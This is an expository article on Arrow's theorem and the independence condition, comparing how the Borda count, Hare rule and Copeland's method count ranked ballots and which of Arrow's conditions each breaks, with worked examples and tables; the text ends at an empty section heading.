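# The Borda, Hare and Copeland voting rules as responses to Arrow's theorem

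## Arrow's theorem and the independence condition

Arrow's theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet five conditions, each of which looks modest by itself. The most disputed condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two, not on their opinions of other options. The Borda count, the Hare rule (better known as instant-runoff voting) and Copeland's method are well-known ways of counting ranked ballots, and all three break this condition. Theorists disagree about whether this is a fault in the rules or in the condition.

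### Ranked ballots and the majority cycle

A ranked ballot lists the candidates in one voter's order of preference. The candidates can be policies, public projects or distributions of income as well as people running for office. A *profile* is the full list of rankings that voters submit in one election. In Arrow's theorem, a voting rule takes a profile and yields a *social ranking*, which is the group's ordering of the candidates from best to worst, possibly with ties. Most real elections need only a winner, but Eric Maskin (2024) explains in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* that Arrow saw the full ranking as a contingency plan that lets the group move to its second choice if the first proves unavailable.

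Rankings show the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength, so a voter who slightly prefers A to B and one who cannot stand B may submit identical ballots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people.

The obvious way to combine such ballots is *pairwise majority*, which compares two candidates by which of them more voters rank higher. With only two candidates, this is ordinary majority voting. With three, the group can compare each pair, but the results may not form a consistent ranking. For example, suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C from first to last, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B.

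Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. A consistent person who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a *majority cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

A cycle leaves the group without a best candidate and gives power to whoever sets the agenda. Suppose the three voters take the candidates two at a time and drop the loser. If A meets B first, A survives and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B survives and then loses to A. If A meets C first, C survives and then loses to B. In each case, the candidate who is left out of the first vote wins. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow thought Congress had recently produced such a cycle over federal aid to education, when choosing between no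 aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

### The five conditions

Condorcet, his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda and their successors took particular voting rules and studied their properties. Arrow worked in the other direction. He wrote down properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have all of them. In the form that has since become standard, with x and y standing for any two candidates, the conditions are these:

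- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible profile. Nobody may declare some combinations of ballots out of bounds. With three candidates there are 13 possible rankings, counting those with ties, so for three voters the rule has to cope with 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking. Any two candidates are comparable (one stands above the other, or they tie), and if x stands at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x stands at least as high as z. Cycles are out.
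- *Unanimity*, also known as weak Pareto. If every voter ranks x above y, the social ranking puts x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no voter whose every strict preference reappears in the social ranking whatever the other voters want. A "dictator" in this technical sense gets x above y even when everybody else prefers y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If each voter ranks x and y the same way in one profile as in another, the social ranking of x and y is the same for both profiles.

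An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the last condition. It compares the cycle above with a second profile in which voter 1 ranks the candidates B, A, C, voter 2 ranks them C, A, B and voter 3 ranks them B, C, A. Candidate B has moved on every ballot, but voter 1 still prefers A to C, and voters 2 and 3 still prefer C to A. A rule that satisfies independence must therefore place A and C in the same order for both profiles.

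Arrow's theorem can now be stated in one line: *with three or more candidates, no rule meets all five conditions.*

In the 1950 version, instead of unanimity, Arrow assumed that a candidate who rises on some ballots and falls on none never loses ground in the social ranking. He also assumed that the social order of every pair of candidates depends on the votes. From these two assumptions and independence, he derived unanimity as the first step of his proof. He wrote that the conditions were "value judgments and could be called into question".

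Pairwise majority shows how near a rule can come. It respects unanimity, has no dictator, and satisfies independence by construction, since a comparison of x with y never involves anyone else. Its one fault is that its verdicts sometimes fail to form a ranking. (Maskin books the same fault under unrestricted domain, because majority rule would pass every test on a set of profiles without cycles.)

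### Why the conditions clash

A result similar to Arrow's has a shorter proof if we assume more than he did, namely that the rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.

Independence requires that the order of any two candidates in the social ranking depend only on how each voter compares those two. An official could therefore strike C from every ballot and still work out the order of A and B. Jean-Marie Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, shows that a rule satisfies independence exactly when it settles each pair separately and builds the social ranking from the results. With m candidates there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so an independent rule for three candidates amounts to three separate two-candidate elections.

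How should a group decide an election between two candidates? The mathematician Kenneth May gave an answer in 1952. He considered three properties:

- *Anonymity*: if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if two candidates trade places on every ballot, they trade places in the result.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if x rises relative to y on some ballot, x does not fall relative to y in the result, and if the two had tied, x now comes out ahead.

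May's theorem is that majority rule is the only two-candidate rule with all three properties. The proof is short for three voters with no ties on their ballots. By anonymity, only the tally matters. If a 2–1 tally in favour of A produced a tie, then by neutrality a 1–2 tally would too. But a single voter who switches from B to A turns 1–2 into 2–1, and by positive responsiveness that switch must break the tie in A's favour, so a 2–1 tally cannot produce a tie. If a 2–1 tally for A made B the winner, then by neutrality a 1–2 tally would make A the winner, and A would lose by gaining a supporter, which positive responsiveness also forbids. Two votes must therefore beat one, and a 3–0 tally must have the same result, since one more supporter cannot hurt.

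Under independence, the result for each pair of candidates depends only on how voters rank that pair, so by May's theorem each pair must be decided by majority rule. On the three ballots above, majority rule puts A over B, B over C and C over A, which is not a consistent ranking. Therefore no rule that treats voters and candidates equally and responds positively to votes can combine unrestricted domain, social ordering and independence.

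The problem can arise with any number of voters from two upward. Two added voters with opposite rankings, such as A, B, C and C, B, A, cancel each other in every pairwise comparison, so any odd number of voters from three upward can produce the same cycle. For even numbers, such pairs can be added to two voters who rank the candidates C, A, B and B, C, A. With these two voters, A ties with B and B ties with C, so in any proper ranking A would tie with C, but both voters prefer C to A. The problem also remains with more candidates if every voter ranks the extra ones at the bottom.

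The full theorem is stronger because Arrow assumed much less. Anonymity would rule out a company in which some shareholders have more votes than others, but non-dictatorship allows this as long as no shareholder always prevails. Neutrality would rule out requiring a two-thirds vote to overturn the status quo. Arrow has no such condition, and independence alone lets a group use one procedure for A against B and a different one for B against C. The standard version also replaces positive responsiveness with unanimity, which is all it needs. Weighting votes or giving some candidates an advantage therefore doesn't avoid the impossibility. At least one of the five conditions has to be given up, and critics have proposed weakening each of them.

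### Independence and the removal of a candidate

Arrow's "independence of irrelevant alternatives" concerns changes in the ballots while the candidates stay the same. Many people take it to be about candidates entering or leaving a race. Richard Darlington (2017), for example, defines a violation as a case in which the winner may change "when votes are recounted after one of the losers drops out". That is a reasonable concern, but it is a different condition, since the ballots stay the same and a candidate is removed. This *removal version* of independence requires that removing one candidate leave the group's ranking of the others unchanged. Blin suggests that "independence of *preferences for* irrelevant alternatives" would have been a more accurate name for Arrow's condition.

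Arrow caused much of the confusion. To motivate his condition in 1950, he imagined an election in which every voter submits a complete ranking and then one of the candidates dies. Arrow argued that the group should remove the dead candidate's name from the rankings and apply its procedure to the names that remain, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He then restated the point as a comparison between two sets of rankings that agree on the candidates under consideration, and his theorem uses this restated condition.

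His numerical example also shows a failure of the removal version, since no voter changes any preference. Three voters rank four candidates, and their first to last choices get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, ahead of z with 8. Every voter ranks y below x. But if y is removed and the remaining places score 3, 2 and 1, x and z tie at 7.

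It takes one further step to turn this into a failure of independence proper. Keep all four candidates on the ballot, but let each voter move y to last place. The rankings become x, z, w, y for two voters and z, w, x, y for the third. Nobody has changed sides between x and z, yet x no longer leads:

| Candidate | Original ballots | y deleted | y last on every ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 7 | 10 |
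| y | 7 | – | 3 |
| z | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| w | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Scholars disagree about whether Arrow confused the two conditions. In 1973 Paramesh Ray distinguished several notions of independence that had gone under similar names in economics and psychology. In the same year Bengt Hansson argued that Arrow had confused his condition with another one. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman argued in 1991 that he had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with the critics at least about the example. It is natural to suppose that everyone's preferences stay the same when a candidate dies, so the example contains only one profile, while the condition requires two. Blin calls the example irrelevant to the condition, but goes on to argue that strategic voting makes it relevant after all.

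The 1950 paper contains some evidence that Arrow knew the difference between changing the ballots and changing the set of candidates, even though his example of the independence condition wrongly changes the candidates. Shortly after the example, he remarks that the condition supposes "a fixed set of alternatives" and concerns changes in what individuals want. He says that consistency between choices from larger and smaller sets of candidates comes from the requirement that the group have a ranking. He pictured society ranking all the options once and then choosing the highest one available, so that if a candidate died, society would simply move further down the list it already had.

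The slip matters less than it might seem, because the two conditions are closely related. Suppose a rule satisfies the removal version for every set of candidates. Then we can remove candidates one at a time until only x and y remain, without ever changing the order of those two. With only x and y left, their order depends only on how voters compare them, so the same must be true in the full set of candidates, which is what independence requires. Anyone who accepts Arrow's intuition about the dead candidate for every set of candidates and every removal must therefore accept his condition too.

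The converse does not hold. A rule could adopt voter 1's ranking when there are four candidates and voter 2's ranking when there are three. It would satisfy independence for each number of candidates, since one voter's comparison of x and y settles their order. Yet removing the fourth candidate can reverse the social ranking of the other three. Deriving the removal version from independence requires an additional assumption that links elections with different sets of candidates.

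The usual assumption is that an absent candidate is equivalent to one whom every voter ranks last. Maskin adopts it on the ground that a candidate ranked last by everyone has no effect on how the others fare. Under this assumption, independence implies that removing a candidate does not change the collective order of the others. Moving the candidate to the bottom of every ballot does not change how any voter compares the others, so by independence their collective order stays the same. By the assumption, deleting the candidate from the bottom does not change that order either.

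The assumption is safe for the rules that matter most here. If everyone ranks y last, then y takes no first choices from anyone, loses every pairwise comparison, and adds the same number of points to each rival under a count like the one in Arrow's example. But the assumption can fail under other rules, such as one in which each ballot gives one point to every candidate except the one ranked last. If everyone ranks y last under this rule, all the other candidates tie, with a point from every ballot. If y is removed, one of the others must be last on each ballot and get no point from it, so the tie may break.

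Deleting a name from the ballots shows what would have happened without that candidate only if voters would have ranked the others in the same order anyway. Blin borrows a restaurant example from the game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner who knows nothing about the restaurant prefers steak to spaghetti, as the safer order. On learning that lobster is also available, the diner takes this as a sign of a good kitchen and now prefers spaghetti to steak. A candidate can similarly change how voters rank the others by bringing up an issue that makes voters see them differently, and recounting the old ballots will not reveal this change.

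### Spoilers

In politics, a losing candidate whose presence changes which of the others wins is called a *spoiler*. Maskin gives an example based on a stylized version of the 2016 Republican presidential primaries. Forty percent of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio. Twenty-five percent rank Rubio first, then Kasich, then Trump. The remaining 35 percent rank Kasich first, then Trump, then Rubio. Plurality rule counts only first choices, so Trump wins with 40 percent, although 60 percent of voters prefer Kasich to him. Maskin represents Rubio not running by having every voter rank him last. Kasich then gets 60 percent of the first choices and wins, so Rubio is a spoiler. Since no voter's ranking of Kasich relative to Trump differs between the two cases, plurality rule violates independence too.

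When leaving a candidate out has the same effect as ranking them last, every spoiler violates independence in this way. But a rule can violate independence without a spoiler, for instance when a third candidate's position affects only who finishes second. Maskin, who favours the Borda count, defines a spoiler more narrowly, as a candidate who does harm by taking first places on some ballots. He argues that a weaker condition than Arrow's is enough to prevent this.

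Dan Usher (2017), in *Interpreting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, holds that the theorem is really about spoilers and that talk of dictators has misled people. The majority cycle supports his view under the broad definition of a spoiler. Suppose that a rule, after breaking any tie, elects A from the three ballots A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer C to A, so C would have won under majority rule if B had not run. B therefore loses but changes the winner from C to A. If the rule elects B or C instead, the same argument applies with the candidates' names rotated.

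A textbook from Macmillan presents a similar argument as a "weak version" of Arrow's theorem. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate by pairwise majority. With three or more candidates and an odd number of voters, no system that always produces a winner can both satisfy independence and elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The spoiler argument uses a weaker condition, that the rule reduces to majority voting when only two candidates stand, which the Borda count, the Hare rule and Copeland's method all satisfy.

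## How the three rules count ballots and which conditions each breaks

The Borda count, the Hare rule and Copeland's method can elect three different candidates from the same ballots. Suppose 100 voters rank four candidates as follows, from first choice to last:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 32 | A, C, B, D |
| 27 | D, B, C, A |
| 21 | C, B, A, D |
| 15 | B, A, D, C |
| 5 | B, C, A, D |

Candidate A has the most first choices, with 32. Candidate B has only 20, but no voter ranks B last. Candidate C is the Condorcet winner, as the next table shows. Each row gives one candidate's votes against each of the others. For example, B has 68 votes against A, because everyone except the 32 voters in the first group prefers B to A.

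| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total votes | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 32 | 47 | 73 | 152 | 1 |
| B | 68 | – | 47 | 73 | 188 | 2 |
| C | 53 | 53 | – | 58 | 164 | 3 |
| D | 27 | 27 | 42 | – | 96 | 0 |

### The Borda count

With m candidates, the *Borda count* gives m−1 points to the first choice on each ballot, m−2 to the second, and so on down to 0, then ranks candidates by their total points. With four candidates, the places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. B's 20 first places, 48 second places and 32 third places earn 60 + 96 + 32 = 188 points. C gets 164 points, A 152 and D 96. The Borda count therefore elects B, and its social ranking is B, C, A, D.

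For the Borda rule with m candidates, Arrow and Maskin both give m points to a voter's first choice, down to 1 for the last. Every candidate gets one more point per ballot than when the scores run from m − 1 to 0, so the final order is the same.

A candidate's Borda score always equals its figure in the "total votes" column of the table of pairwise contests. A ballot that ranks a candidate in place k out of m gives it m−k points, one for each rival ranked below it. The same ballot also counts as one vote for the candidate in the pairwise contest against each of those rivals. Adding up all the ballots therefore gives the candidate's total votes across its pairwise contests. B gets 68 votes against A, 47 against C and 73 against D, which add up to its Borda score of 188.

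The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* uses this fact to explain what divided Borda from Condorcet. Both men compared candidates two at a time. Condorcet counted how many of these contests a candidate wins, while Borda also took account of the size of each win or loss. In the 100 ballots, C beats B by 53 to 47, which gives C a six-point lead over B in Borda's count. But B gets 15 more votes than C does against A, and 15 more against D, so B finishes 15 + 15 − 6 = 24 points ahead.

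### The Hare rule

The *Hare rule* begins by counting each ballot's first choice. A candidate with more than half of the first choices wins. Otherwise the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the highest-ranked candidate still in the race. The count repeats until someone has a majority. Americans usually call this ranked-choice voting, Australians preferential voting and the British the alternative vote.

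| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 20 | 21 | 27 |
| 2 | 47 | – | 26 | 27 |
| 3 | 73 | – | – | 27 |

B drops out first, one vote behind C. Fifteen of B's ballots go to A and five go to C. In the second round, C is one vote behind D and drops out too. Most of C's ballots rank B next, but B is already out, so all 26 go to A. The Hare rule elects A over D by 73 to 27.

An election can stop there, but Arrow's theorem concerns complete rankings. Maskin obtains one by placing each candidate above those who dropped out earlier, as do Pandit and Cutrone (2023) in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*. On these ballots the Hare ranking is A, D, C, B, so the Borda winner comes last. If a candidate reaches a majority early, the count has to continue to rank the others, but this cannot change the winner, because a candidate with more than half of the ballots never has the fewest.

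France elects its president by a related method, which holds a runoff between the two candidates with the most first choices. With three candidates this amounts to the Hare rule, provided that voters keep the same preferences for the runoff. With four or more, the results can differ, because a candidate who starts in third place or lower can still collect enough ballots to win under the Hare rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 19 voters:

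| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | D, B, C, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |

A and B have the most first choices, so they go to a runoff, which A wins by 10 to 9. Under the Hare rule, C is eliminated first and its three ballots go to D, who then has seven. B now has the fewest, so B is eliminated and its five ballots also go to D, who beats A by 12 to 7.

The table of pairwise contests determines the Borda scores but not the Hare result. A ballot ranking A, B, C and one ranking C, B, A cancel each other in every pairwise contest, as do ballots ranking B, A, C and C, A, B. Replacing the first pair with the second therefore leaves every pairwise tally unchanged, but A loses a first choice and B gains one, which can change who is eliminated in a close race.

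### Copeland's method

*Copeland's method* ranks candidates by the points they earn in pairwise contests, regardless of the margins. A candidate gets one point for each rival they beat and half a point for each tie. Some definitions use wins minus losses instead, which gives the same ranking because a candidate with W wins and L losses against m − 1 rivals has (W − L + m − 1)/2 points by the half-point method.

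On the 100 ballots, C beats both A and B by 53 to 47 and D by 58 to 42, so C has three points. B has two points, A has one and D has none. Copeland's method therefore elects C and gives the social ranking C, B, A, D.

A Condorcet winner always wins under Copeland's method. Such a candidate has m−1 points, and nobody else can have more than m−2, because everyone else has lost to the Condorcet winner. More generally, if the pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking, Copeland's method reproduces it, since a candidate higher in that ranking beats more of the others. The method goes beyond pairwise majority only when there is a cycle, where counting wins still produces a ranking, though often one with ties.

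| Rule | Winner | Social ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | B, C, A, D |
| Hare | A | A, D, C, B |
| Copeland | C | C, B, A, D |

The Borda and Copeland rankings differ only in the order of B and C. The Hare ranking is further from both because it puts D second, although D loses every pairwise contest. D begins with 27 first choices and needs no transfers to outlast B and C. Many voters rank B or C second, but under the Hare rule a second choice has no effect until the voter's first choice is eliminated.

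### Breaking independence

A rule breaks independence if the social ranking of x and y differs between two profiles in which each voter's ranking of x and y is the same. The majority cycle provides such a pair of profiles for all three rules. On the ballots A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each candidate has three Borda points, one first choice and one pairwise win, so every rule gives a three-way tie. If the first two voters move B to last place, the ballots become A, C, B; C, A, B; and C, A, B. No voter has changed their ranking of A and C, but C now leads A by 5 to 4 in Borda points, by 2 to 1 in first choices and by 2 to 1 in pairwise wins, so all three rules place C above A.

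In this example, a tie becomes a lead. All three rules can also reverse the order of two candidates, each in a different way.

**Borda.** If every voter in the 100-ballot example moves A and D below both B and C, each ballot gives three points to whichever of B and C the voter prefers and two to the other. Since 53 voters prefer C, C gets 53 × 3 + 47 × 2 = 253 points, and B gets 47 × 3 + 53 × 2 = 247. B led C by 24 points before, and now C leads B by six, even though no voter has changed their preference between B and C.

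The reason is the 15 ballots that read B, A, D, C. The gap in points between two candidates on a ballot is one more than the number of candidates between them. These ballots place A and D between B and C, so each gives B a lead of three points instead of one. If those 15 voters alone switched to B, C, A, D, they would reverse the result, because C would gain 30 points and lead B by 194 to 188. Maskin's modified independence condition, which is weaker than Arrow's, allows the ranking of two candidates to depend on how many candidates voters place between them.

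In a small group, changing one ballot can produce the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem gives an example in which one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, B leads A by 8 to 7. If the first voter switches to A, C, D, B, still ranking A above B, then B falls to 6 and A leads with 7.

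Arrow's 1950 example, in which x leads z until y is removed from the ballots, depends on the same feature of the Borda count. Two of the three voters rank y between x and z, so removing y halves the lead that each of those ballots gives x. Under the Hare rule and Copeland's method, x wins with or without y, because two of the three voters rank x first.

**Hare.** On the original 100 ballots, the Hare rule puts A first and B last, although 68 voters prefer B to A. If every voter moves D to last place, the 27 ballots that read D, B, C, A become B, C, A, D, and the 15 that read B, A, D, C become B, A, C, D. The first choices are now 47 for B, 32 for A and 21 for C. D has no first choices and is eliminated, followed by C. All of C's ballots go to B, who beats A by 68 to 32. The order of A and B has reversed, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

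The 27 voters preferred B to A in both profiles, but in the first their ballots counted for D in every round, and B was eliminated before any of them could count for B. D is also a spoiler in the first profile, since B would win if D did not stand.

An even smaller change has the same effect. Suppose one of the 21 voters who rank the candidates C, B, A, D moves C down one place and votes B, C, A, D. B now has 21 first choices and C has 20, so C drops out first instead of B. C's 20 ballots go to B, giving B 41 to A's 32 and D's 27. D drops out next, and B again beats A by 68 to 32, even though the only change was that one voter moved C down a place.

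**Copeland.** The 100 ballots contain no cycle, so Copeland's ranking agrees with every pairwise majority. A failure of independence needs at least one profile in which the majorities do not form a ranking, because otherwise the method follows the majority between x and y both times. Three voters are enough:

| Voter | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z, w | x, y, z, w |
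| 2 | y, z, w, x | y, x, z, w |
| 3 | z, w, x, y | x, y, z, w |

In the first profile, x beats y by two votes to one. But x loses to z and w, while y beats both, so Copeland's method ranks y above x, with two wins to x's one. In the second profile, every voter has moved z and w to the bottom and changed nothing else. Now x beats all three rivals and y beats two, so x ranks above y. In both profiles, voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y and voter 2 prefers y to x.

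Third candidates thus affect Copeland's ranking of x and y through their own contests with x and y. The margins of those contests don't matter, so voters can move z and w up or down without affecting the ranking, as long as every contest has the same result.

### The remaining conditions

*Unrestricted domain.* All three rules give a result for any set of complete rankings. Maskin, and Pandit and Cutrone, assume that voters never rank two candidates equally. The standard version of Arrow's theorem allows ties, so each rule needs a way to count them. The Borda count can give two candidates tied on a ballot half a vote each in their pairwise contest. Copeland's method can compare the number of voters who rank x above y with the number who rank y above x, and ignore those who rank them equally. The Hare rule can divide a ballot equally among the candidates tied for first place on it.

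*Social ordering.* The Borda count and Copeland's method rank candidates by score, and the Hare rule ranks them by the round in which they are eliminated. Scores and rounds have an order, possibly with ties, so none of these rules can produce a cycle.

All three rules satisfy non-dictatorship because they treat all voters alike. If one voter's strict preferences always prevailed, every other voter's would too, since swapping two voters' ballots doesn't change the result. But that is impossible when one voter prefers x to y and another prefers y to x.

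*Unanimity.* If every voter ranks x above y, then every ballot gives x more Borda points than y, and x has the higher total.

Copeland's method ranks x above y whenever every ballot does. On such ballots, everyone who ranks y above a third candidate z also ranks x above z. So if y beats z, x does too, and if y ties with z, x at least ties. Candidate x therefore gets at least as many points as y from contests with third candidates. It also beats y, which earns it a point that y does not get, so its total is higher.

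### Unanimity under the Hare rule

Published accounts disagree about whether the Hare rule, also called instant-runoff voting, satisfies unanimity. Maskin considers it easy to check that the rule satisfies unanimity, unrestricted domain and non-dictatorship. Pandit and Cutrone's table of 13 voting systems lists it among those that can violate unanimity. Both accounts rank candidates by order of elimination, placing those who drop out later above those who drop out earlier. The disagreement comes from how the rule treats candidates whom no voter ranks first.

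Suppose every voter ranks a first, x second and y third. Pandit and Cutrone's version of the Hare rule removes all candidates tied for the fewest first choices at once and gives them the same rank. Since x and y have no first choices, they tie, although every voter prefers x to y. This violates unanimity, which requires x to rank above y.

Maskin does not discuss this case for the Hare rule, but he raises it for plurality rule. He argues that if everyone prefers x to y, then x must have more first choices than y. In a footnote, he concedes that this is not quite accurate, since x may have none, and sets the exception aside as a "small qualification". With the same qualification, his claim about the Hare rule is correct. Suppose everyone ranks x above y and at least one voter ranks x first. As long as x remains, x has at least one first choice and y has none, so y must be eliminated before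 x.

Hare therefore violates unanimity only when every voter prefers one candidate to another and nobody ranks either of them first. Plurality rule gives both candidates zero votes, so it violates unanimity on exactly the same profiles. This explains why Pandit and Cutrone found identical violation rates for the two rules when they tested them on 10,000 random profiles for each combination of voters and candidates.

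One version of the test treated every collection of ballots as equally likely, regardless of who cast which ballot. With three voters and three candidates, the Hare rule violated unanimity in 10.92 percent of profiles. The exact figure is 10.7 percent, because a violation requires all three ballots to be identical, as they are in 6 of the 56 possible collections. With three voters and six candidates, the rate rose to 62.69 percent. Three voters can rank at most three candidates first, so at least three candidates get no first choices, and the voters often all agree on the order of some pair of these. With ten voters, the rate was below 1 percent for every number of candidates tested, and with 30 or more, no violations occurred in the simulations. The problem could matter to a small committee ranking many job applicants, but would hardly matter in a public election.

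Under the Hare rule, the winner is the same whether candidates with no first choices are eliminated together or one at a time. They leave before anyone who has first choices, and since no ballots are counting for them, their departure gives nobody else any new votes. If everyone ranks x above y, then y has no first choices, so y is eliminated and cannot win.

Removing tied candidates one at a time does not by itself restore unanimity in the rest of the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions using a tie-breaking rule to choose which of the lowest candidates to remove. If officials drew lots between x and y in the example, they might remove x first, and y would then rank above x even though every voter prefers x. The tie-breaking rule therefore has to take account of the ballots. It is enough for the rule never to remove a candidate while another with the same total ranks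 below that candidate on every ballot. With this addition, the Hare rule satisfies unanimity on every profile.

Another way to restore it is to build the ranking from a series of winners. The Hare winner takes first place, the winner of a new count without that candidate takes second, and so on. Since y cannot win any count that includes x, x always ranks above y. But this can produce a very different ranking. On the 100 ballots, A wins the first count. Without A, C has 53 first choices and wins immediately. Without A and C, B beats D by 73 to 27. The ranking is A, C, B, D, whereas the usual method gives A, D, C, B.

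The contrast matters if the social ranking is to serve as Arrow's contingency plan. The usual Hare ranking puts D next if A withdraws, but a recount of the same ballots without A would elect C, with D far behind. The usual ranking therefore fails the removal version of independence as well. Ranking successive winners would solve this problem but still break Arrow's condition, because B, which is third in that ranking and below A, becomes the winner when every voter moves D to last place.

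### Arrow's original list

Arrow's 1950 requirement that a rising candidate never lose ground implies *monotonicity*, which means that raising a winning candidate on some ballots, with nothing else changed, never makes that candidate lose. Under the Borda count, a candidate who rises gains points, and no rival gains any. Under Copeland's method, a rising candidate cannot do worse in pairwise contests, and the contests between other candidates stay the same. Both rules therefore meet Arrow's condition. The Hare rule is not monotonic, because raising a candidate can change who is eliminated and leave that candidate facing a stronger final opponent. It therefore fails two conditions on the 1950 list, and handling ties better would not change that.

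All three rules meet Arrow's other 1950 requirement, that the order of every pair depend on the votes, because x wins if everyone ranks x first.

The table below adds monotonicity to the five standard conditions and includes pairwise majority for comparison. Of the 13 systems Pandit and Cutrone list, pairwise majority is the only one that satisfies independence and the only one that can fail to produce a consistent ranking.

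| Condition | Borda | Hare | Copeland | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social ordering | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unanimity | Yes | Depends on how ties are broken | Yes | Yes |
| Non-dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

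## The argument that ranked voting must give up independence

Defenders of the Borda count, the Hare rule and Copeland's method disagree about which rule is best, but they share a starting point. By Arrow's theorem, any way of turning ranked ballots into a social ranking of three or more candidates must break at least one of his five conditions. They argue that a public election cannot do without the other four, so independence has to go. Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, describe this as the usual response among voting theorists and give the rules of Borda, Hare and Copeland as examples. In full, the argument runs as follows:

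1. Voters submit rankings of the candidates and nothing more.
2. The count must give a result for any set of ballots.
3. No voter may prevail regardless of how everyone else votes.
4. If every voter prefers x to y, the group must rank x above y.
5. The result must be a consistent ranking, from which officials can read off a winner.
6. By Arrow's theorem, no rule for three or more candidates can meet all these requirements and independence as well.
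7. Ranked voting must therefore give up independence.

Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept some failures of independence. But the theorem gives no reason to think that giving up independence does the least harm. Someone who considers independence essential could use the same theorem to reject premise 5, for instance. The argument also leaves open which rule to adopt. A count that gave 100 points for a first choice and 2, 1 and 0 for the other places would meet the same four conditions as the Borda count.

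Premise 1 matches the ballots that these three rules use, though having voters grade the candidates instead would be another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The case for giving up independence therefore depends mainly on premises 2 to 5.

### Restricting the ballots

Pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's conditions except that its results may not form a ranking. Nobody would need to give up independence if voters' preferences never produced this problem. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black identified a type of profile that prevents cycles, called *single-peaked*. In such a profile, the candidates can be placed on a line from left to right so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of tax rates. A libertarian may want a low rate and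 a socialist a high one, but each likes other rates less the further they are from that ideal.

Suppose the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks two candidates equally. Let M be the middle voter's favourite when the voters are arranged along the line by their favourites. The middle voter and everyone further right prefer M to any candidate on M's left, and together they form a majority. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers M to any candidate on M's right, so M is the Condorcet winner.

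This also rules out cycles among the candidates below the winner. If we delete all but three candidates, the ballots are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two. That can't happen in a three-way cycle, where each candidate loses to one of the others. With an odd number of voters, the absence of three-way cycles is enough to make the majority preferences a consistent ranking.

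With an even number of voters, ties can still prevent majority voting from giving a consistent ranking. The earlier ballots C, A, B and B, C, A have this problem, even though they are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem describes a remedy based on a 1980 idea of Moulin's. It adds a "phantom" voter with a fixed ballot that is single-peaked on the same line. The number of voters is then odd, and the result for each pair still depends only on how the real voters rank that pair.

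Discussion may bring voters' preferences closer to this pattern by getting them to see the options along a common dimension. In 2013, List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean found evidence consistent with this in polls that recorded participants' preferences before and after group deliberation.

However, a voting rule has to handle any ballots people cast. In the last section's election with 100 voters, 58 voters rank D last, 27 rank A last and 15 rank C last. Only the two candidates at the ends of the line can come last on single-peaked ballots, so these ballots are not single-peaked, although their majorities form a consistent ranking. In 1966 Amartya Sen found a weaker condition that also prevents cycles when the number of voters is odd. Of any three candidates, there must be one whom no voter ranks first among the three, one whom no voter ranks second, or one whom no voter ranks third. The 100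 ballots don't meet this condition either. With D left out, they include the orders A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C, so A, B and C each come first, second and third on some ballots.

A single unusual ballot can break either condition. Holliday and Kelley argue that we cannot expect every democratic institution to adopt a constitution that throws out all the votes whenever the ballots together fail a mathematical test. An authority could instead fix the line in advance and check each ballot separately, but it would then reject votes because of the opinions they express. A mild restriction would not help, because a typical proof of Arrow's theorem needs only three candidates whom voters are free to rank in any way.

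### Accepting a dictator or overruling a unanimous electorate

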